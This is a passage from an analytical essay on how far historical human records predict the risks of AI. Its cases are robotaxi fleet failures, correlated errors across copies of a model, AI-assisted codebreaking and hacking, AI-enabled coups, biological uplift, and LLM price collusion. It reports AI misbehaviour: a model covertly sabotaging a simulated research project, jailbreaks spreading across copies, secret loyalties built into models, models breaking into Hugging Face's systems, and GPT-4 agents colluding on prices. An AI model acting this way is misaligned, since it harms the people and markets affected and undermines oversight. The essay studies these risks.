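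Quartz notes that critics want more evaluations from outside Waymo, which supplied much of the data and took part in many of the studies. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, provide one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, although they too had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures. They removed trivial crashes from the driverless total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. To do this, they read the description of each driverless crash from mid-2021 to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard, including the doubtful cases. On this measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate. Waymo reports a larger reduction for injuries, but the 68% figure also covers minor crashes, and the two methods are very unlikely to share the same error.

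Both comparisons apply only to the mapped city streets with hardly any snow where Waymo operates. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it may still do worse than a careful driver. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, which left fewer people to injure. This does not affect the airbag figures, because airbags still go off in an empty Waymo car.

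### Why deaths take so many miles

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet with the same rate has a 5% chance of driving about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

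The 275 million miles must be free of deaths. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles for the same claim, even if another driver had caused the crash. Either distance would support only the claim that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

The number of miles needed depends on what is counted. Teoh and colleagues count vehicles involved in fatal crashes instead of deaths, and they leave out freeways. Their data imply about 2.2 human drivers in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show parity after only 136 million miles without a fatal crash. They found no fatal crash in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same record. Waymo does not yet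 publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful one.

For crashes, the human record provides the kind of test a skeptic of AI hazards would want. Researchers counted crashes by human drivers and by the AI system on similar roads, and the AI system did better. Because they could measure the result, they did not have to guess whether human caution or fear of injury would transfer to software.

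### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. But sometimes a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

Requesting help from a remote worker is a sensible precaution for a single car. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted it when the service was new, and that it had worked well in smaller outages. In this larger outage, too many cars sent requests at once. If, for example, remote workers can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive eight, a blackout that raises the number to 20 adds ten cars to the queue every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are standing at intersections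 even though each has behaved normally, and the next car to send a request will wait 20 minutes for an answer.

According to the timeline that Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars coped for hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise far above their usual number, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not continue without help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully.

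According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. (SFCTA also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.) A commentary at Stanford CIS, a center at Stanford's law school, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately.

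In Fortune (2025), the driverless car specialist Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. If he is right, no amount of testing a single car would have revealed the problem. The crash statistics would not reveal it either, because Waymo's comparison includes a stopped car only if something hits it. The delayed ambulance therefore changes none of the figures in the table.

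### The Wuhan stoppage

On March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. No blackout triggered the failure. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars standing in the middle lanes of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides. According to Firstpost, police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of other vehicles running into the stranded taxis.

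*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, says that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers and stopped where they were, as designed. It adds that one passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road because neither the emergency button nor the car's telephone brought effective help. The column's explanation of the stoppage is plausible but unconfirmed. Baidu had still not published the cause when it resumed service in some outer districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

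Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators stopped issuing new licenses for driverless vehicles and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews. The suspension applied to the whole industry, not just Baidu, and lasted until July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). A draft national standard would require a car's own computer to handle a lost connection instead of leaving the problem to remote staff.

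California adopted new rules for driverless cars in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and officials can electronically order the cars out of an area (Zhou 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Some of the rules carry out an existing state law, so they were not simply a reaction to the blackout. According to the trucking site CDLLife, the state can also now limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it, which would make little sense for a human driver, who drives only one car at a time.

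### The same average with a different worst day

Counts of individual human crashes contain no events like these. Human drivers stall, fall ill and freeze at intersections, but they rarely do so in the same minute for the same reason. An analyst who knew the exact rate at which human drivers stall still could not infer from it how a driverless fleet's stalls would be distributed over time.

Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping in the road on a given day. The fleet will average one stopped car every ten days. The table compares a fleet whose cars fail separately with one whose cars all fail together.

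| | Cars fail separately | Cars fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stopped cars per year | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Days with a stopped car | About 35 a year | One every 27 years |
| Cars stopped on such a day | Almost always one | 1,000 |
| Chance of a year without any stopped cars | Practically zero | 96% |

Both fleets have the same base rate, but only the second can block a city. The last row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on an incident record, because the second fleet looks safer after a year. It has probably had no incidents, while the first has had a few dozen embarrassing ones.

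Failing together also does more harm per car. If the city has 20 tow trucks and each needs an hour to remove a car, a single stopped car blocks the road for an hour. When 1,000 stop at once, the last one leaves after 50 hours, and the average car is in the way for more than 25. The same number of failures therefore causes about 25 times as much obstruction, even before anyone counts the ambulances caught in the traffic. (Insurers worry about correlated claims for a similar reason.)

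Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers often describe a fleet by the share of its failures that have a common cause. If that share is 10% in this example, the whole fleet will stop on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. If 100 cities each have such a fleet, and the fleets fail independently of one another, a whole fleet will stop in one of those cities about every three years.

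Cars that share a fault do not always fail at the same time. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled the cars in June 2026 because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. Every car had the fault, but each had to come across a construction site before it could fail. Such incidents happen one at a time and show up in a rate per mile. Scale is also an advantage here, because one software update can correct the whole fleet, while human drivers have to learn the same lesson separately. In the blackout and the cloud failure, by contrast, the trigger reached many cars in a short time.

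### When people fail together

The human record does contain shared failures, though not in the crash statistics, and bank runs are the classic example. Depositors who would normally leave their money in a bank have good reason to withdraw it once others start to, because the last in line may get nothing. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, 2023, and the bank expected them to request another $100 billion the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's review of its collapse. Nobody could have predicted withdrawals on this scale from the average rate at which individuals close their accounts.

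Faulty software updates are an even closer match for a driverless fleet. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The computers had different owners and uses and were in different countries, but they had all received the same file.

Robotaxis depend on central servers and common software, as office computers and mobile phone networks do. Such systems had failed many times before the Wuhan stoppage, so historical evidence could bear on the risk of one, even though the human crash record could not. A skeptic who said in 2024 that a city's robotaxis would never all stop at once, because drivers never do, would have been using the wrong reference class. Drivers do the same task as robotaxis, but dependence on shared systems is more relevant to this kind of failure.

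The two kinds of precedent also differ in how failure spreads. Each Windows computer crashed regardless of what happened to the others, whereas the depositors reacted to one another. AI agents could fail in either way, because they may run on the same model and may also act on one another's messages.

### Copies of a language model

A developer can run many thousands of copies of one language model, all with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. If a certain kind of document misleads one copy, it will probably mislead the others. A trick that gets past the model's safeguards can spread online within hours and will work on every copy until the developer blocks it, whereas a con artist who fools one bank clerk has to start again with the next.

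Copies of a model with identical weights can behave differently, because models generate text partly at random. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, covertly sabotaged the simulated research project in only about half of its runs. But the same circumstances raise the probability of misbehavior in every copy. If 1,000 agents encountered a trigger with a similar effect on the same day, several hundred might act on it.

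A second check on important work also helps less when the reviewers share weaknesses. Suppose a human reviewer misses one dangerous change in ten. If a second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, both will miss only one in 100. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and always misses the same changes, the pair will still miss one in ten. If the second reviewer misses 60% of what the first missed, the pair will miss six in 100. Predictions based on the record of human pairs would be far too optimistic in either of the last two cases.

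Models from different companies can still make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same design tended to make more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A developer therefore cannot assume that two models' errors are independent and multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong. The study does not show that AI models are more alike than human reviewers are, since some of the agreement may come from questions with tempting wrong answers that attract people as well.

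### Behaviors that appear after a billion uses

Scale can also make a very rare behavior regular, even without a shared trigger. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every 100 million conversations. A developer who tests it on 10,000 conversations has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing this. If the public has a billion conversations a day with the model, it will give dangerous help about ten times a day.

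Human rates can be misleading here because people act so slowly. An employee who makes one decision a minute for 2,000 hours a year makes 120,000 decisions, so one offense per million employee-years is one per 120 billion decisions. A model that offended at the same rate per decision and made a billion decisions a day would offend about three times a year.

The rule of three is little help to developers at this scale, since 10,000 tests without a failure would still allow 300,000 failures a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues, gets more information from the same tests by estimating how probable misbehavior was for each query, rather than recording only whether it occurred. If a query has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, this method treats it as closer to a near miss, while a simple count would nearly always record a success.

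The probability is practically zero for most queries but much higher for a few. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities in a sample rise in a regular way as the sample grows, so they could extend the trend to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, and for behaviors as different as helping with dangerous chemicals and attempting to gain power.

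This method improves on counting and uses no human data. But extending 10,000 tests a thousandfold covers only 10 million conversations, which the imaginary service above would have in under 15 minutes. The developer must also know which behavior to look for. And the forecast assumes that people will use the model roughly as the testers did, so it could be badly wrong if thousands of users tried a newly discovered trick on the same afternoon.

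### What the copies have in common

To check for scale, researchers need to ask how many copies act at once and what could affect them all. For a robotaxi fleet, that would include the driving software, the maps, the cloud servers, the mobile network, the remote staff and the city's traffic lights. For AI agents, it would include the model, its instructions, the tools it can use and the news it reads. Researchers should measure exposure to these shared triggers in days rather than in miles or conversations.

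Analysts can estimate the average day and the worst day separately. Human incident data remain a useful benchmark for the average day. For the worst day, analysts can look at outages in other systems that depend on the same kind of shared part, or deliberately cut off that part in a test and count how many cars stop.

The list also shows which precautions would work. If a company sends an update to ten cars and waits a day before sending it to the other 990, a fault that stops cars immediately will strand only those ten. A staged update would not have helped in San Francisco, because the blackout was the trigger and cars with older software would have met the same dark signals. Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so they request help less often. These changes should help in the next blackout but may help less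 in an earthquake, a case raised in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), because an earthquake could cut the cars off from the network that carries the warning. A car that can pull over without help would be safer in both situations.

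## Checking for new capabilities: codebreaking, hacking, coups and biological attacks

Driverless cars do a job that people already do, but many AI failure scenarios depend on something that people have tried and failed to do, or have never had the means to try. A record of failed attempts shows how hard a task was, given the skill and effort of the people who tried. It may no longer show how hard the task is for someone who has more skill or puts in more effort.

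Suppose 1,000 people have each failed to lift a 500-kilogram stone. By the rule of three, the next person's chance of lifting it is below 0.3%. The same record gives no limit for a crane, because the rule applies only if the next attempt resembles the earlier ones. The failures show that a crane would have to be stronger than any of those people to lift the stone, but someone has to examine the crane to find out whether it is strong enough. If nobody had tried to lift the stone, the record would not show that the crane needs to be stronger than a person.

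### Trust that rests on failed attacks

People trust many ciphers mainly because attempts to break them have failed. Banks and websites have used one encryption method, RSA, for decades. It relies on multiplying two large prime numbers being easy, while recovering them from the product, called factoring, is very slow. Experts have searched since the 1970s for a fast way to factor on ordinary computers, and none has published one.

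Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence in a cipher should come from its ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny, not from the absence of attacks. (She is a Turing Award-winning cryptographer and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.) A cipher that nobody has studied may have no known successful attacks, just like one that experts have failed to break for forty years, but it deserves far less trust.

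Even when experts have failed at a task, that evidence can go out of date. In 1977, Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a certain 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Hundreds of volunteers factored it in 1994 with a better method and their own computers. Two years later, a newer method factored a 130-digit number in a fraction of the computing time.

### Two factoring records in 16 days

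Researchers measure progress in factoring with a published list of challenge numbers. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest one that anybody had publicly factored had 829 binary digits, or bits. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, reports that Eric Lu then factored one with 862 bits. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one with 896 bits, and Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, credits the company's model Claude with helping. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, both men used AI coding agents to adapt existing software to idle GPUs, the chips that also run AI models. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the effort for the larger number at ten days and about 30 GPU-years. (One GPU-year is one chip running for a year.)

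Neither record required new mathematics. The time that the standard method takes to factor a number *N* grows roughly in proportion to:

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

The table applies this formula to numbers of other sizes, starting from 30 GPU-years for 896 bits. The results are rough, partly because the formula doesn't include the need for more memory.

| Size of number | Work compared with 896 bits | Estimated effort |
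|---|---|---|
| 829 bits (the record from 2020) | One seventh | 4.5 GPU-years |
| 862 bits | Two fifths | 12 GPU-years |
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 GPU-years |
| 1,024 bits (older keys) | 30 times | 900 GPU-years |
| 2,048 bits (common today) | 35 billion times | 1 trillion GPU-years |

Factoring the 896-bit number takes only about seven times as much work as factoring the 829-bit one, and computers improved a great deal in the six years that the 829-bit record stood. The record probably lasted because few people thought beating it was worth the programming, which the AI agents then did. The six-year gap was therefore poor evidence that 896-bit keys were nearly unbreakable.

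2,048-bit keys are hard to break because of the computation required. With the standard method, a million GPUs would need about a million years. Faster programming would hardly help, but a better method could. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys and cut the cost of forging signatures made with them. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

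### Weaknesses that had always existed

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, and urged the operators of sensitive government networks to replace those systems faster (NSA, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies are not publishing their methods and have not named the algorithms.

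Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

The joint statement describes the weaknesses as mathematical and says that they "have always existed", so the ciphers were just as weak during the years when nobody publicly broke them. Their clean record reflected what human experts had managed to find. Two companies found weaknesses within a short time, so finding them probably took a level of skill or effort that the best AI models now supply and that developers in other countries may soon have too. This is somewhat uncertain, because the statement does not specify whether the companies found the same weaknesses or how much their human researchers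 contributed.

The public record of broken ciphers was never complete. Designers at IBM knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it secret until academics had published it around 1990. A spy agency that breaks a cipher has good reason to keep that secret, so the public record could include almost none of these successes. Whitehouse called the latest discovery new, but he could hardly know what every other government has found.

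### What held

Some people reacted as if all encryption had failed. False rumors that AI had broken RSA spread on social media even before the announcements (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the companies' findings did not break 2,048-bit RSA, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). The price of Bitcoin fell sharply anyway, although no public evidence suggests that the findings could reveal the keys to anyone's wallet. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery.

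The findings also do not weaken the post-quantum standards, which are newer US encryption standards designed to resist future quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics, and AI had tested them too. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the standards. One paper describes a new quantum attack, and the other three support the security of lattice methods.

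The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) judges the attack far from practical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, would not come close to completing it against the weakest versions of the two main standards. The group expects other researchers to improve the attack. It also considers Anthropic's lack of success against a simpler design, unstructured lattices, meaningful evidence that this design is secure.

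A failed attack by a strong AI system can therefore update an old record. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who hopes that AI will give people real confidence in the mathematical problems that survive its attacks. But outsiders still need to know how heavily the systems were attacked, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each.

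Partial successes are useful in the same way as near misses. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The weakened version scrambles the data fewer times than the full cipher, and cryptographers attack such versions to measure the full cipher's remaining safety margin. The model also significantly weakened HAWK, a newer method of signing documents digitally. Neither result affected any system in use, but HAWK's short record of withstanding human attacks turned out to be poor evidence of its security.

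### Hacking and the flaws that nobody bothered to use

Most hackers look for mistakes in software rather than breaking ciphers. They have to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to get in. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model could do both on its own. OpenAI took a similar precaution in September with its Astra model, which had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

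In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, which put Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws.

An AI that is better at writing exploits could still make old incident data misleading. Jay Jacobs and colleagues estimated in *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (2020) that attackers had used only about one in twenty of the software flaws published over a decade. Companies can't fix everything at once, so many sensibly start with flaws similar to ones that attackers have used before. Some of the other 95% are useless to an attacker, but others have probably stayed unused only because writing an exploit took a skilled person too long. If AI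 makes that work much faster, attackers could start using flaws that companies had safely ignored for years.

AI also changes how much time defenders have. Suppose attackers usually need three weeks to turn a newly announced flaw into a working exploit, and a hospital installs every update within two weeks. The hospital will have a clean record. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital will be exposed to each new flaw for up to 13 days, even though it installs updates as quickly as before.

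Even with an exploit, attackers still have to avoid detection inside a network, and a ransom gang has to collect its money without revealing who it is. But detection can be slow. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company later acknowledged in a report described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it could have reacted sooner.

Defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws too. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covers an open letter in which more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organizations had only months to prepare. Some of the signatories sell the tools they recommend, but governments have given similar warnings. According to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), years of underinvestment in technology have left British organizations with old weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit.

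### Coups and the people who can refuse

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). But in *Modernization* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. A skeptic could cite this finding against the idea that someone might use AI to seize power in a rich democracy.

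The skeptic would first need to know what prevented such coups. One constraint, as attempts elsewhere show, is that coup leaders need many other people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this constraint by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could deploy AI systems openly loyal to one person instead of to the law. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the armed forces later use. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, persuasion or hacking.

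Needing fewer helpers can make a plot much more likely to stay secret. Suppose a plot needs 50 key people, and each has a 5% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the plot has about an 8% chance of staying secret (0.95^50). With five key people, the chance is about 77%. Real soldiers, however, do not decide independently. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that they mostly try to join the side they expect to win, so a plot can gain or lose hundreds of supporters at once.

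Copies of one AI model could be even less independent. If the developer has trained a secret loyalty into the model, every copy might obey an illegal order. If the developer has trained the model to reliably refuse to help with coups, a plotter might be unable to recruit any copy. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to let outsiders check models for secret loyalties, share access to the most capable systems among several groups, and train models to refuse to help with coups.

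For now, the constraint mostly still holds, because people staff armies, police forces and courts. It would weaken only as those institutions hand over their work to AI, and they can decide how much to hand over and on what terms. The income threshold is harder to interpret. If rich democracies have survived because too many people would refuse to join a coup, AI could remove that obstacle. If they have survived because powerful people there have too much to lose, the historical record may remain a better guide, since a plotter with an army of machines would still risk a comfortable life.

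### Biological attacks and hands-on skill

Biological attacks have been rare, and few have killed anyone. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its repeated attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 are an exception. The FBI concluded that the sender was a government scientist who had worked with anthrax for years, which suggests that a lack of such experience has constrained other attackers.

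People learn many practical laboratory skills by working next to someone experienced, and written instructions often leave these skills out. AI could therefore lift the constraint only if it can teach or replace them. Researchers have tested this in several ways.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), a RAND study, teams posing as attackers wrote plans. Experts found no significant difference between the plans of teams with a language model and those of teams with only the internet. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) consists of difficult written questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 answered about 44% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties.

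A model's good score on written questions does not show that a beginner using that model could do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models or only the internet while attempting a series of harmless laboratory tasks over several weeks. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, which is no real difference.

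The trial is reassuring, but too few people finished for it to detect a moderate effect. Across all the tasks combined, the best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved greatly since then. Their failures are evidence only about attempts with that level of help, and this evidence goes out of date just as evidence from failed attacks on ciphers does.

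Even if AI could teach laboratory skills well, an attacker would still need enough time to make mistakes without attracting attention, and materials that some suppliers sell only after checking the buyer and the order. Governments can strengthen these barriers however capable AI systems are, for example by requiring every supplier to carry out the checks.

### Skill is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who worry about AI give too much weight to ability in general. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. People are powerful mainly because of their tools and institutions, and those will also limit what an AI system can do. A system that plans very well has little power if it has no money, no legal authority and no access to machinery.

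Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and getting organizations to adopt those products, which is much slower. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they think many kinds of knowledge will still require slow experiments on people or in the physical world. In a later essay, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they add that no level of AI ability will suddenly affect the economy or safety.

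Their argument fits coups and biological attacks fairly well. Coup plotters cannot use robot soldiers that no army has bought, and people in the laboratory trial still struggled with the practical work despite having expert-level advice. The argument would fit coups less well if a war led governments to adopt military AI quickly.

Codebreaking is much harder to reconcile with it. Finding a mathematical weakness requires no factory, license or experiment on patients, and a single attacker can exploit it without waiting for others to adopt anything. Defenders are slower because they have to replace ciphers in millions of devices. Anthropic and OpenAI originally expected to take several years to switch their systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The NSA points out that some ciphers are built so deeply into hardware that owners may have to replace the device.

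The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple test for whether a switch to a safer cipher will come too late. Let *x* be the number of years data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to switch and *z* the years until someone can break the current cipher. The switch will come too late if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, because an attacker can copy encrypted data now and read it later. The NSA believes that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. If a hospital needs four years to switch and its records must stay private for 20, its current cipher has to last 24 years. A break expected in 30 years would do no harm, but if AI brings it forward to ten, records the hospital sends today are already at risk.

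Defenders can sometimes adopt new protections quickly, however. Whitehouse estimates that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, largely because browsers and phones update themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favor defenders. That is plausible for a company that can check its code before releasing it, but the tools do little for a hospital whose equipment no longer gets updates.

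### Is the missing ingredient one that AI supplies?

To check for new capabilities, researchers need to list everything the act requires and ask which of these things past attackers lacked. They then ask whether AI supplies it, and how much of it. (The earlier sorting of constraints into those of the world, institutions and the person is a good place to start the list.)

A hypothetical crime shows why the amount matters. Suppose 1,000 people want to commit it each decade. One in 100 has the skill, one in ten can get the materials, and half of those with both the skill and the materials escape detection long enough to succeed. If these factors are independent, the expected number of crimes is 0.5 per decade, and the chance that a decade has none is about 61%. The table shows how the same starting point leads to very different forecasts.

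| What changes | Expected crimes per decade |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| AI doubles the number of people with the skill | 1 |
| AI gives everyone the skill | 50 |
| AI gives everyone the skill, and suppliers' checks cut access to materials to one in 100 | 5 |
| AI gives everyone money, but nobody lacked money | 0.5 |

Assuming that skill and intent are independent probably understates the effect of AI. People who spend years acquiring a rare skill usually have careers to lose, so they may be less likely than others to want to commit the crime. If only one in 1,000 would-be criminals has the skill, the estimated rate before AI is only 0.05 per decade. The rate after AI gives everyone the skill is still 50 per decade, so the increase would be a thousandfold instead of a hundredfold.

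Researchers can often measure how much of an ingredient AI supplies without waiting for a crime. They can have people do a harmless version of the task with and without AI, as in the laboratory trial, or have a model attack a cipher and publish how much effort it took. If they find that AI adds little, they should record which models they tested and repeat the test when developers release better ones.

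## Testing people and AI in the same setting: price collusion and war games

When it is unclear whether a human constraint would also hold back an AI system, researchers can sometimes give people and AI systems the same task and compare what they do. Both groups need the same information, choices and scoring. Crash statistics already allow such a comparison for driverless cars. For harms that nobody would cause for an experiment, such as rigged markets or nuclear war, researchers have to build an artificial market or crisis.

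### Why larger groups of human sellers rarely collude

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without agreeing to, because each expects the others to respond to a price cut with their own. Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, use a market in which three sellers each charge either 100 or 60, and 24 customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If everyone charges 100, each seller earns 800 a round. A seller who alone cuts the price to 60 earns 1,440, a gain of 640. But if the others then cut their prices too, each seller earns 480 a round, 320 less than at the high price, so two such rounds cancel the gain.

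With two sellers in the same market, half a round of low prices would cancel the gain from cheating. With four, it would take three and a half rounds, so cheating is more tempting. In the laboratory studies that Normann and Sternberg review, people's behavior roughly fits this arithmetic. Two sellers can sustain high prices, four or more usually cannot, and the results for three sellers conflict. A skeptic could cite this record to argue that pricing software will not collude in a market with several sellers.

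### Adding algorithms to human markets

Normann and Sternberg tested the effect of software by letting a simple algorithm set prices for one of the three sellers in some markets. It charged the high price in the first round. In each later round, its chance of charging the high price equaled the share of its rivals that had done so in the previous round. The other players did not know how it worked.

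Markets with the algorithm had significantly higher prices than all-human ones. The seller that used it earned significantly less than its rivals, probably because the algorithm was slow to retaliate. If one rival kept its price low, the algorithm still had an even chance of charging 100 and selling nothing. Players behaved much the same whether or not they knew that an algorithm was present. In markets with four sellers, the published version of the study found no significant difference with and without the algorithm. The algorithm therefore seems to have raised prices only at the market size where human results were already mixed.

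That algorithm followed a fixed rule. Tobias Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2024) instead studies algorithms that learn to set prices by trial and error, and compares them with people in the same simulated market with two or three sellers. Werner found that markets can become more collusive when algorithms replace people. With two sellers, prices tended to rise with the number of algorithms. With three, algorithms weakened competition if most sellers used one and the human sellers were inexperienced.

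### Language models as sellers

Self-learning algorithms of this kind need long and costly training, which may put companies off. Language models can start setting prices immediately. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds at a time. Each copy saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. The copies could not communicate and were told only to maximize long-run profit. They still ended up charging more than competing sellers should.

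Small changes in the instructions, of a kind a shop owner could write without intending collusion, had a large effect on prices. One version told the model not to take actions that "undermine profitability", while another mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. GPT-4 answered correctly when the researchers asked about this, so the second version added no new information. Yet prices were substantially higher with the first version, and sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose.

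With the first version, the model's written plans also mentioned avoiding price wars more often. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier round, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. It set substantially higher prices than before. Researchers can't return a human manager to an earlier decision with different plans, so they can learn more about causes from the AI in a comparison than from the people.

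### When the sellers differ

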